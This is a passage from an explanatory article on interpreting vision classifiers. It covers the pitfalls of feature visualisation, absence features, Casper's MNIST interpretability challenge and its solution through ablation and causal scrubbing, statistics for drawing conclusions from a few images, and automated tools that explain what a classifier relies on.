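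The limit on the rate of change is the most realistic of the helpful assumptions, but it is demanding. Suppose some pixel is black in one extreme image and white in the other. The impossibility result then applies unless changing every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range always changes the output by less than a fifth of the output's range. Ordinary networks can change their answer after alterations too small for people to see. Training a network to withstand such alterations should help, which fits the finding that people learned more from the synthetic images of a robust ResNet-50. However, nobody has shown that this training limits the output's rate of change enough for the guarantee to hold.

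It may seem surprising that linear functions can fail. Take two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and two classifiers:

$f = 0.99a - 0.01b + 0.01 \qquad g = 0.01a - 0.99b + 0.99$

$f$ and $g$ both have their highest output, 1, when pixel $a$ is white and pixel $b$ is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. If both pixels are white, $f$ gives 0.99 and $g$ gives 0.01. The images that produce the highest and lowest outputs show whether lightening each pixel raises or lowers the output, but not how much each pixel matters. A penalty on large pixel values can solve this problem.

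The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed about a prediction's largest error on any image. It doesn't show that trained networks usually behave as badly as the counterexamples. People who saw visualisations predicted activity better than chance, so some real units must behave as people expect from the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues reply that for each such unit there is another possible function with the same extremes that would mislead the same person, and the person has no known way to tell which one they are looking at. It is not known whether ordinary training favours the functions that are easier for people to interpret.

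The argument also applies to top-scoring photographs, because two functions can share their ten highest points and differ almost everywhere else. It is therefore not a reason to prefer photographs to optimised images.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started feature visualisation from photographs that strongly activated the unit and measured how sharply the optimisation changed direction at each step. People tended to understand units better when the direction changed less in the first steps (a correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path was from a straight line, had almost no correlation with understanding (0.02), and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

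### Units that respond to unrelated things

A single optimised image can show only one way of getting a high output. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which apparently share no visual feature. Someone who saw only an optimised cat face would reasonably call the unit a cat detector. *Zoom In* (2020) calls such units polysemantic and says that neural networks often contain them. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by letting several features share each unit.

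*Feature Visualization* recommends making several different images of the same unit. A simple way to do this is to optimise the images together and subtract a penalty for similarity:

$\sum_i f(x_i) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(x_i, x_j)$

Suppose a unit's activity is 10 for a cat and 8 for a car, and the similarity is 1 for two images of the same thing and 0 otherwise. Two cats score $20 - \lambda$, while a cat and a car score 18. The car therefore appears only if $\lambda$ is greater than 2.

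A very large penalty can also lead to choosing images that don't activate the unit at all. With three images, a second cat adds $10 - \lambda$ to the total for the first cat and the car, so an image with no activation is a better choice if $\lambda$ is greater than 10. Researchers should therefore check the activity of each image before treating it as something the unit detects. A poor measure of similarity can also produce three cats in different colours and no car.

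Another approach is to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that researchers have found features with a single meaning in vision as well as language. Features often still mix meanings, though. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports that in one layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, features scored 0.869 for consistency of meaning on text but 0.492 on images. A feature meant for one object could also respond to unrelated patches with similar low-level detail, so these features too may need more than one visualisation.

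### Features whose absence raises the output

Maximisation can also miss features that lower a class's score. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 5 for an Irish setter's coat and falls by 3 for a spaniel's snout. The image that maximises the activation shows the coat and no spaniel, but maximising a unit that ignored spaniels could produce the same image.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activity. They propose looking for the images that lower it most. They measure activity before the network replaces negative values with zero, since that step would hide the suppression. Olah and colleagues had already made images that minimise a unit's activity, but Hesse and colleagues connect such images to absent concepts and test the connection.

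In one experiment, a small network was trained to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, so the number of coloured pixels didn't indicate whether one was green. The "no green" output had a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Maximising this output produced red and blue pixels, which are irrelevant to the rule, while minimising it revealed the green pixel.

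The problem is less severe for handwritten digits than for photographs, which have no standard colour to show that a feature such as a snout is missing. When digits are drawn on a black background, missing ink appears as black pixels, as in the inverted zeros that Liu and colleagues sampled from their multilayer perceptron.

For three ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer before the class outputs. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activity again.

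| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches cut activity by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, compared with about 10% for random patches. Some drop was likely, because the researchers chose these patches for their low activity. But each patch covers less than 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and it suppressed units that the rest of the image strongly activated. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B/16, the vision transformer, where even the most activating patches slightly lowered activity.

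The pictures also suggest that this suppression helps the classifier separate similar classes. Units that helped to identify one dog breed often responded least to a similar breed. For example, one unit important for Border collies had Leonbergers among the patches that activated it least. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers illustrate it with only three units and describe the analysis as qualitative.

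They also show that missing a negative cue can leave a bias in place. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign case contained a coloured patch and no malignant case did. One correction penalised the "benign" output for relying on the patch. A second also penalised the "malignant" output for treating the patch as evidence against malignancy. The table gives the share of correct answers.

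| Correction during training | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch | Both classes, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 51% |
| "Benign" output only | 88% | 17% | 77% |
| Both outputs | 88% | 43% | 81% |

A classifier trained without the bias also got 81% on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their correction removed the bias. The second correction helped considerably, but the classifier still seems to treat the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Adding a patch still reduced accuracy on malignant cases from 88% to 43% (middle column).

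Minimised images share the other weaknesses of maximised ones, in that they can be unnatural and each shows only one way of suppressing a unit. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues already assumes the user has both the maximum and the minimum, so it still applies when minimised images are added.

### Possible and usual causes

Even an accurate visualisation doesn't show how often a pattern affects the classifier's output. Suppose fine red stripes push the "drake" logit above 10 in 90% of the photographs that contain them, and water does so in 40%. Stripes occur in one photograph in 100,000 and water in one in 50. In a million photographs, stripes would account for 9 logits above 10 and water for 8,000. If stripes can produce the highest logit of all, the optimised image will show them, correctly identifying a possible cause of high logits but not the usual one, water.

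High-scoring photographs have the opposite weakness, because some of the features they share only occur alongside whatever causes the high scores. This is still the main argument for optimisation, and the objections above don't refute it.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a related method for finding causes. It gives a vision network a blank white image, artificially raises one internal feature, and prompts an attached language model to describe the image. Since the image is blank, nothing in it can accompany the feature by chance. But the artificial activity may never occur with real photographs, so this method also identifies possible causes rather than usual ones.

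Using optimised images alongside photographs can help. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues optimised images for six concepts, including pool tables, boats and horses. The images were sometimes hard to interpret, but they contained exaggerated features of the right objects and matched the patterns in the most typical photographs. This agreement makes both sources more credible, though both could still be misleading because of the same cue.

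Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm conclusions about it, and always combining it with other methods. Defenders can accept this and still value the pictures as a source of hypotheses, which only have to be worth testing. For example, visualisations helped researchers recover a hidden labelling rule from a small network.

VITAL's pictures for "pineapple" suggest that the classifier may rely on groups of fruit to identify the class. Some of the units most relevant to the class seemed to detect such groups, and many of the training photographs show pineapples in groups. If the classifier does rely on them, a pile of other fruit should raise the "pineapple" logit, and a single pineapple should produce a lower logit than a group of pineapples.

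## Recovering a hidden labelling rule from a small network

Nobody knows for certain how an ImageNet classifier recognises a pineapple, so researchers can't check their interpretation against a correct answer. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, who also led the study of planted triggers, set a challenge with a known answer. He invented a rule that put about half of all MNIST digits in class 1 and the rest in class 0, trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and asked other researchers to work out the rule from the network.

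Entrants could use the network and the digits, but Casper kept the labels secret. He told them that the rule fit in one sentence and that the network labelled 95.58% of test images correctly. He also gave them one image, a handwritten 1, as a hint. To win, they had to find the rule and explain, with evidence, how the network applied it.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won. Heimersheim published their solution that May as StefanHex (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. They found that class 1 combines two opposite kinds of image: those similar to the hint image and those similar to its inverse, a black 1 on a white background. Everything in between is class 0. (The summary at the top of their post contains a slip and puts both the extremes and the middle in class 0. The rest of the post makes it clear that the extremes are class 1.)

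### From a V shape to a guess

The network has two layers of filters, each followed by pooling, which reduce an image to 400 numbers. The next layer turns these into 200 numbers, one per neuron, and the last layer computes the two logits from them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn focused on the 200 neurons. They used principal component analysis to find two directions that accounted for about 90% of the variation in the neurons' activity, and plotted every digit along them.

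The digits formed a V, with those the network put in class 0 at the corner and those it put in class 1 along both arms. The researchers therefore had good evidence that class 1 contained two kinds of image before they had interpreted any of the pictures.

They then used feature visualisation. Images optimised for the logit difference, the two main directions and the two arms were not very clear. Images optimised for individual neurons were more useful. Many showed a striped version of a handwritten 1, and many others showed a similar shape with light and dark reversed. Neurons of the first kind moved an image along one arm of the V, and neurons of the second kind moved it along the other.

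All the neurons that mattered pushed the network toward class 1, and the researchers took this as a sign that class 0 might be "just everything else". If so, class 0 has no pattern of its own that a picture could show.

Next, they added the hint image to the plot and found that it was the outermost digit on its arm. So they looked at the outermost digit on the other arm, a handwritten 0, but this "didn't lead anywhere". They then went back to the pictures of the neurons, tried the inverse of the hint image, and found that it matched the direction of the other arm perfectly.

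The 0 was a poor clue because MNIST contains no black digits on white backgrounds. A heavy 0 has a lot of ink around the centre and little in it, so it may be about as close to an inverted 1 as any digit in the dataset. But most people would see a 0 and guess that the class consists of 1s and 0s. Here the optimised images had an advantage over selected ones because they could show a pattern that the dataset lacks.

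### The rule as a band of scores

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then looked for a formula that would reproduce the network's labels. They settled on a dot product, which multiplies matching pixels and adds up the results:

$s = \sum_i x_i\,(c_i - 0.5)$

Here $x_i$ is a pixel of the digit, from 0 to 255, and $c_i$ is the matching pixel of the hint image, from 0 to 1. A digit is in class 0 if $s$ lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and in class 1 otherwise. Of 60,000 digits, about 17,000 have $s$ above this band, 14,000 below it and 29,000 inside it.

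They reached the formula partly by trial and error. For each candidate, they checked whether the scores separated the two classes cleanly and plotted the scores against the main direction of the neurons' activity. The plots were more useful for improving the formula because they showed how closely each candidate followed what the network computes, even for digits far from the edges of the band.

If we treat every pixel of the hint image as either black or white, $s$ is half the difference between the digit's ink on the hint's stroke and its ink elsewhere. A digit is then in class 0 if its ink off the stroke exceeds its ink on the stroke by the equivalent of 61 to 136 white pixels. A typical handwritten 1 contains only about 60 white pixels' worth of ink in total, so even one that misses the stroke completely would fall near the lower end of this range.

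The phrase "similar to a 1" is therefore somewhat misleading. MNIST has only about 6,700 handwritten 1s among its 60,000 training digits, so most of the 17,000 digits above the band must be other digits, probably thin ones with some ink near the middle. Those below the band have a lot of ink away from the stroke. A person looking through these images might conclude, partly correctly, that the network measures how heavy the handwriting is.

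The formula gives the same label as the network for 96.2% of digits, while always answering "class 1" would match about half. The network mislabels 4.4% of test digits, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't necessarily expect a simple rule to do better. If both figures applied to the same images, the formula would match Casper's secret labels for between 91.8% and 99.4% of them, depending on how often it disagrees with the network on digits the network gets wrong.

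It is probably near the top of that range, because the secret rule turned out to be almost the same. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, explains that he used the L1 distance between each digit and the hint image, which is the sum of the differences between matching pixels. Small and large distances meant class 1, and medium ones meant class 0. For a black and white hint image with $N$ white pixels, and with brightness measured from 0 to 1,

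$L_1 = N - \frac{2s}{255}$

so a band of dot products is also a band of distances. The real hint image has some grey pixels, which makes the relation approximate. It also follows that the hint image had to be at the end of its arm, since its distance from itself is zero.

### Switching off the detectors

A formula that matches the labels doesn't show how the network produces them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn claimed that 48 of the 200 neurons detect images like the hint, 31 detect images like its inverse, and the other 121 do nothing useful. They tested this by switching off (ablating) groups of neurons.

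They first set the neurons to zero, which gave misleading results. The "inverse" detectors have a negative value when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero turned them partly on. If each of the 31 neurons rested at −0.2 and added its value to the logit difference, setting them all to zero would raise the difference by 6.2 for every image. In the real network, setting them to zero moved almost all digits into class 1. Someone who expected the detectors to rest at zero could have concluded that they work against class 1, when they actually favour it.

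The researchers therefore switched neurons off by setting each one to its lowest value on any digit in the dataset, which is close to its resting value. They also divided the digits into those closer to the hint and those closer to its inverse. For digits closer to the inverse, switching off the "inverse" detectors left about 50% of labels unchanged, while switching off the other group had hardly any effect. For digits closer to the hint, the results were reversed.

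They describe 50% as random chance, but the network is probably not guessing. If the dividing line runs through the middle of the band, the inverse side contains about 14,000 digits from class 1 and 14,500 from class 0. Moving all of them to class 0 would leave 51% of the labels unchanged. The hypothesis therefore predicts this result if a digit goes to class 0 whenever its detectors are off.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026), which studies language models, argues that an ablation result needs matched controls and should hold on data that the researchers didn't use to choose what to ablate. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's experiment partly meets the first condition. Each group of detectors serves as a control for the other, so the damage can't come just from disabling several dozen neurons. Repeating the test on new digits would have strengthened the case.

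### Swapping activity between images

Their last test used causal scrubbing, a method introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Any explanation of a network implies that some differences between inputs don't matter. Causal scrubbing replaces the activity in each part of the network with activity from another input that is equivalent under the explanation, then checks whether the output stays the same. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a unit that only detects whether a number is even. Replacing its activity for one even number with its activity for another should change nothing.

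Redwood Research prefers such swaps to setting activity to zero or to its average, because either can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. The trouble with the "inverse" detectors is an example. A swapped value comes from a real input, so the neuron's activity stays within its usual range and loses only its connection with the current image.

For the MNIST network, the researchers made all of the following swaps at once.

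| Neurons | Current digit | Replacement activity comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 48 "hint" detectors | Above the band | A digit with a similar score |
| 48 "hint" detectors | Inside or below the band | Any digit inside or below the band |
| 31 "inverse" detectors | Below the band | A digit with a similar score |
| 31 "inverse" detectors | Inside or above the band | Any digit inside or above the band |
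| 121 others | Any | Any digit |

After these swaps, the network's activity for one digit combined parts of its activity for several others. The network still gave 93% to 94% of digits their original label. The share fell below 93% only when the researchers allowed "similar" scores to differ by more than 1%. If they had swapped activity between digits without regard to the score, only about half of the labels would have stayed the same.

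They conclude that about 6% of the network's behaviour doesn't fit their hypothesis. A rough calculation suggests that this adds little to the known misfit. Suppose the network departs from the formula on 3.8% of digits, independently from one digit to the next. The labels before and after the swap each follow the formula 96.2% of the time, so they agree in $0.962^2 + 0.038^2$, or 92.7%, of cases. The detectors therefore seem to account for almost everything that the formula does.

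Causal scrubbing was the most demanding test Heimersheim and Hobbhahn ran, and they call it the most rigorous test of their results, but stricter tests exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, compares three formal ways to test explanations like theirs and ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive. The original version allows swaps only between inputs that the explanation treats as exactly equal, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn loosened this requirement slightly. Redwood Research lists the requirement as a weakness for features that vary continuously, so the change was sensible.

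A more important limitation is that causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses the related problem that two explanations can both pass perfectly if they predict the same outputs, even if they describe different internal steps. The swaps therefore can't show whether the network computes something more like a dot product or more like a distance. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the network's labels, but it does for understanding how the network calculates them.

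It is also unclear how good 93% is in general. A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later wrote that they didn't really know what its percentages meant, although results around 95% would have inclined them to accept an explanation as basically correct. Redwood Research's own explanations of two small language-processing networks reached 72% and 86%, but those figures measure how much of the network's performance survives rather than how many labels do. The standard is still hard to meet for larger systems. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trained language models to be easier to understand, and its explanations did not fully meet it.

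### Why one picture could not show the rule

The band has its middle at −12,534 and extends 4,772 to either side, so a digit is in class 1 if

$|s + 12{,}534| > 4{,}772$

This resembles the "edge" classifier described earlier, whose opposite patterns cancel in an average. Optimisation has a different problem, because the score for class 1 rises in both directions from the middle. A search produces the hint image if it starts on one side and the inverse if it starts on the other. Either image would be accurate, but someone who saw only one would miss about half of class 1.

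The search's starting point may also favour one answer. If the hint image has 60 white pixels, random static has an average $s$ of about −42,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. This is far below the band, so a search that started from static would tend to find the inverse and never show a 1. Noise averages would not help either, because Casper's rule puts practically all static in class 1. The network may treat static differently from the rule, since it learned only from digits.

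Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's picture for the logit difference was unclear, which suggests a mixture of the two patterns. The neurons in each group respond to slightly different shapes, and an artificial image may be able to activate some from both groups. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their first pictures for the separate arms were not very clear either, and each arm should involve only one pattern.

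The individual neurons gave clearer pictures because the network happened to assign the two patterns to different neurons. In a network with many polysemantic neurons, the same step could have produced 200 confusing pictures. The lesson from the V shape is more general, because the shape showed that the class had two parts before anyone tried to describe it. Separating a group of images by the network's internal activity and then interpreting each part is much safer than looking for one property that the whole group shares.

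Another researcher, who later published a solution to a second challenge from Casper, had guessed that one of the two classes consisted of "slightly slant-y" images, with strokes running from top left to bottom right. The guess may have reflected a real pattern, since images that resemble one handwritten stroke tend to share its slope. However, the rule doesn't measure slope, and a property of one part of class 1 can't explain why the other part belongs there. The same researcher was extremely confident in Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's answer after reading the first paragraph of their summary. The right rule was evidently much easier to recognise than to find among the many properties that a group of digits can share.

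### How much the hint helped

The hint made the problem much easier. Someone who suspected that the rule involved similarity to the hint image could have sorted the digits by their distance from it, run the network on them, and seen class 1 at both ends and class 0 in the middle. They would then have needed to find only the two limits of the middle band. Casper regrets giving the hint, because one person used it to find the rule by experimenting with the network's outputs, without examining its internal workings.

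He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint. The order of their steps partly supports this, because they found the V shape and the two kinds of neuron before they used the hint image. They could then have looked at the outermost digit on each arm, as they did for the second arm, and one of those digits was the hint image itself. They would still have had to guess that this digit was the template and not just a good example of a 1, and the misleading 0 on the other arm shows how easily such a guess can fail. The hint contributed less to the other half of the answer, the inverted 1, because that idea came from the pictures of the neurons.

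### Casper's assessment

Casper set the challenge because he thought researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks through their internal computations, too often chose problems that suited their methods. In his challenge, they had no say in the rule or the network. He called the result a clear win for the field and considered the causal scrubbing test its most compelling evidence. He didn't think his challenges had been too easy, because several other people who tried them had told him they were stuck. But he described the problems as completely artificial and wanted future ones to be closer to real use, which led to the competition with planted triggers in an ImageNet classifier. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* still sets small puzzles, publishing networks trained on tasks such as counting the distinct symbols in a list and inviting readers to work out the method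 each has learned.

In the second challenge, Casper trained a small transformer to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes defined by a rule with several arithmetic conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network computed its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that recovering it was infeasible because the network had never learned it. In Casper's reading, the network labelled each pair by interpolating from nearby training examples. He accepted the solution with reservations and took it as a warning against assuming that a network contains a neat program just because one produced its training labels.

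## What a few examples can establish and how to test it

The winners of Casper's challenge checked their rule against 60,000 digits, but researchers often look at only about ten images in each group. A few images can support some conclusions well and others hardly at all.

### When no image shows a property

Suppose a researcher looks at ten images from a bin and none of them contains a closed loop. If loops occur in a share $p$ of the whole bin, ten independent images all lack one with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. The largest share that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no loops in $n$ images is the 95% upper bound:

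$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$

| Images examined, none with the property | Share the property could still have |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if none of ten images has a loop, a quarter of the bin could still have one. Likewise, if all ten have a loop, the true share is probably at least 74%, which isn't enough to conclude that every image in the bin has one.

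Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives $3/n$ as a shortcut for the bound when the sample is larger than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also covers other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for ten images rises to 37%.

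*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects. Thoroughness also matters with noisy images, because people can easily overlook a faint shape. If they notice only half of the loops, the bound for ten images doubles to 52%.

Images from a sampler are rarely independent, which weakens the bound further. Suppose each new image has a 90% chance of keeping the previous image's loop, or lack of one, and a 10% chance of being a fresh draw. Then 200 images contain only about 21 fresh draws, and the bound rises from 1.5% to about 14%. Liu and colleagues deleted duplicates before people rated their sampled images, but this doesn't solve the problem because images that differ by a single pixel remain.

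They also checked how many ratings they needed. For their multilayer perceptron, they divided the logits into 40 bins and plotted precision against recall with 10 to 50 rated images per bin. The curve settled at 40 to 50 images per bin, which is at most 2,000 ratings, compared with the 60,000 labels in the MNIST training set. The researchers expect the number to differ between models. They think a few dozen images per bin were enough because a network's representative inputs follow learned patterns.

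This guidance is useful for estimating an average rating. The standard error of a bin's average is at most 0.16 with ten images and 0.07 with 50. But a stable average doesn't rule out rare exceptions, because 50 images can easily miss anything that occurs in less than about 6% of the bin. In the small convolutional network, where people recognised no digits, the curve would have looked stable almost from the start.

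### Base rates

Suppose nine of the ten photographs with the highest "ship" logits show water. If 90% of all ship photographs show water, ten random ones would include at least nine with water about 74% of the time, so the result is no evidence that the classifier uses water. If only half of ship photographs showed water, nine or more out of ten would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and the result would be good evidence that water is associated with high scores.

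When a property is very common, finding it in every top-scoring photograph is weak evidence that the classifier responds to it. If 90% of all the photographs contain water, the top 29 would all have to contain it before the probability of this happening by chance fell below 5%. The classifier may still use water, but the top-scoring photographs are a poor way to find out, because a property that nearly every photograph has can't be much more common among them.

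Choosing the property after seeing the images makes coincidences more likely. Suppose a person might notice any of 100 independent properties, each present in half of all photographs. The chance that at least one appears in nine or more of ten random photographs is about 66%. A person who spots it will probably find it convincing, because they won't consider the 99 properties they didn't notice.

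### Two rules that fit the same ten images

A property can be more common in high-scoring images than in other images without raising the score. The table shows two invented ship classifiers and ten photographs that we can't use to tell them apart.

| Photograph | Water | Horizon | Logit if water adds 5 | Logit if a horizon adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ships at sea | Yes | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| One ship in a dry dock | No | No | 4 | 4 |
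| *Not yet tested:* ship close up in a harbour | Yes | No | 9 | 4 |
| *Not yet tested:* ship stranded on a desert plain | No | Yes | 4 | 9 |

Both rules fit the first ten photographs exactly. One close-up of a ship in a harbour would help to choose between them, but a thousand more photographs of ships at sea would not.

Repeating the analysis on a second dataset can expose this kind of ambiguity. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) matched units in a vision network with labelled objects in two photo datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. One unit best matched "water" in ADE20k but "bird" in Pascal, and another best matched "pool table" in one dataset and "airplane" in the other.

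The scores, which measure how much the unit's response overlaps with the labelled area, suggest why the first label changed. "Water" fitted about equally badly in both datasets, scoring 0.041 in ADE20k and 0.052 in Pascal, but "bird" scored 0.080 in Pascal and replaced it. When even the best label fits poorly, it can easily change with the dataset.

The same thing happens outside vision. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a unit in a language model whose top-scoring sentences in one dataset strongly suggested that it responded to song titles. Its top-scoring sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation.

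### A procedure for testing an interpretation

A researcher who suspects that a classifier uses water to recognise ships could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the hypothesis and a prediction before looking at any new images, for example "replacing the water will lower the 'ship' logit by at least 2".
2. Collect images that played no part in forming the hypothesis, predict which will score high, and then run the classifier.
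3. Compare high-scoring images with low-scoring ones that are similar in other ways, such as the size and angle of the ship.
4. Edit the water in individual images, leave everything else alone, and measure the change in the score.
5. Look for counterexamples: images with water that score low, and images without water that score high.

Predicting scores on new images guards against coincidences. If half of 20 new images score high, someone who guesses will sort about ten correctly, and will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But a good result can't show whether the classifier responds to water or to a horizon if each new image also contains both or neither.

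Editing a few images can separate them. If replacing the water in ten photographs had no systematic effect, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would be 1 in 1,024. Such a result can therefore be strong evidence that the water affects the score, even though ten selected photographs are weak evidence of how common a property is.

Removing the water also adds whatever replaces it. If the researcher replaces the water with grass and the logit falls, the classifier might rely on water or might treat grass as evidence against a ship. Trying sand and concrete too would help distinguish these explanations. The researcher also needs a control edit, such as replacing the sky with a different sky, in case the editing program leaves traces that affect the logit. If replacing the water lowers the logit by 4 on average and replacing the sky lowers it by 1,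 the water probably accounts for about 3 of the 4.

People also need to be able to see the edit. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that an almost invisible change can reverse a classifier's decision without revealing any concept the classifier relies on. It recommends making several different edits to the same image, since one edit may reveal only one of the features that matter.

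Another option is to edit the network's internal activity. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use text captions to find a direction in the activity for each concept, then erase concepts from the activity that an image produces. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the classifier's answer when all the others are erased, and the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some ship images, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the answer. For others, the answer changed only when they erased "bay" and "countryside" together, which tests of single concepts would have missed.

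These results need some caution, partly because erasing one concept can alter others, as Canizales and colleagues acknowledge. For example, captions about harbours often mention boats, so the "harbour" direction may contain part of the concept "ship". To avoid testing every combination, they also assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the classifier away from its original answer. They report evidence for this, but it could fail for an image that contains something the classifier treats as evidence against the class.

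The search for counterexamples can use ordinary labelled images. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It takes examples that contain a suspected cue but have a different correct label, and measures how often the classifier still gives the label associated with the cue:

$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = k \mid \text{cue present},\ y \ne k)$

where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label, $y$ the correct label and $k$ the label associated with the cue. It then compares this rate with the rate for examples without the cue. Suppose a classifier labels 30 of 200 watery photographs without ships "ship", but only 6 of 200 dry ones. A difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 70,000 experiments if water made no difference. Watery photographs also contain piers and ropes more often, however, so the comparison still doesn't prove that water is the cause. *UNMASK* sensibly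 uses it only to decide which cues are worth testing with edits.

### Describing differences between groups automatically

Programs can now carry out much of this procedure. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents an early example, VisDiff, which is designed to describe in words how two sets of images differ. The sets could be the high-scoring and low-scoring images for a class.

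VisDiff draws 20 images from each set and captions them. GPT-4, a language model, uses the captions to generate suggestions about what is more often true of the first set. VisDiff repeats this with new samples to collect more suggestions. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, then rates how well each suggestion fits every image in both sets, and VisDiff ranks the suggestions by how well these ratings separate the sets. Ranking them on all the images weeds out many suggestions that fit the 40 captions only by coincidence.

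The researchers tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. They collected 150 of the pairs by searching the web for similar phrases.

| Difficulty | Example of a pair | First suggestion correct | Best of the top five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Dogs and cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
| Medium | SUVs and sedans on the road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | People doing yoga and people meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |

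These figures include half marks for partly correct answers. GPT-4 wrote the phrases, suggested the differences and marked the answers, so the benchmark may suit GPT-4 unusually well. But its marks agreed fairly closely with those of four people on a sample of 200 suggestions (a correlation of 0.80).

Groups sorted by score are rarely as distinct as these sets. The researchers therefore took 50 of the hard pairs and swapped images between the two sets in each, so that 30% of each set came from the other. Accuracy for the first suggestion fell from 63% to 49%, which is still good for such subtle differences.

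Dunlap and colleagues also compared photographs that two ImageNet classifiers both mislabelled with photographs that they labelled correctly. One of the top two suggested differences was "people interacting with objects". To check this, they used an object detector to find photographs with people. ResNet-50 labelled 67.2% of these correctly, compared with 70.0% of photographs without people. For ResNet-101, the figures were 68.8% and 72.3%. Both classifiers were less accurate on photographs with people, as expected, but the differences are too small for the presence of people to explain most of the errors. People might not cause the extra errors either, since objects in such photographs may be smaller or partly hidden.

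*UNBOX* (2026) can describe what a classifier responds to without comparing groups of images. It repeatedly adjusts a text description, using only the classifier's output probabilities as feedback. Its descriptions suggested that one classifier relied on background vegetation for "daisy" and on outdoor sports surroundings for "baseball player". Because the method searches for whatever activates the classifier most strongly, it shares a weakness with optimised images. It may find something that can cause high scores but rarely matters in practice.

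### An agent that tests its own explanations

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising a hypothesis. The agent is a language model that writes short programs to run the classifier, retrieve the top-scoring photographs from ImageNet, generate and edit images, and summarise what a set of images has in common.

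Once the agent reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes 20 image descriptions. All 20 include the object, but only ten include the property that supposedly raises the score. An image generator draws them and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent studies the results and starts another round of experiments. In one case, it had concluded that a teddy bear detector scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. The highest scores went to images of a child interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its hypothesis. The agent usually stops after two to four rounds. The maximum is ten, which costs about $3 and takes 10 to 20 minutes per round.

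The researchers built 130 artificial classifiers with known flaws to test the agent. Each combines an object detector with a second model that looks for a planted attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. If the attribute is missing, the classifier lowers its score.

The agent's explanations became better at predicting scores over successive rounds. They also predicted scores better than explanations based only on top-scoring images, explanations from an agent that experimented but didn't retest its conclusion, and the best explanation from ten such agents. The last comparison suggests that revising a hypothesis helps more than making ten attempts without retesting.

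The test gives the self-correcting agent some advantage, because the final measure of success is very similar to the one the agent uses to decide when to stop. The flaws may also be easier to describe than many real ones, since the researchers planted most of them with a model that recognises attributes from text. The agent did less well with attributes that go against common associations, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a woman. Li and colleagues think this is probably because its language model tends to produce familiar explanations.

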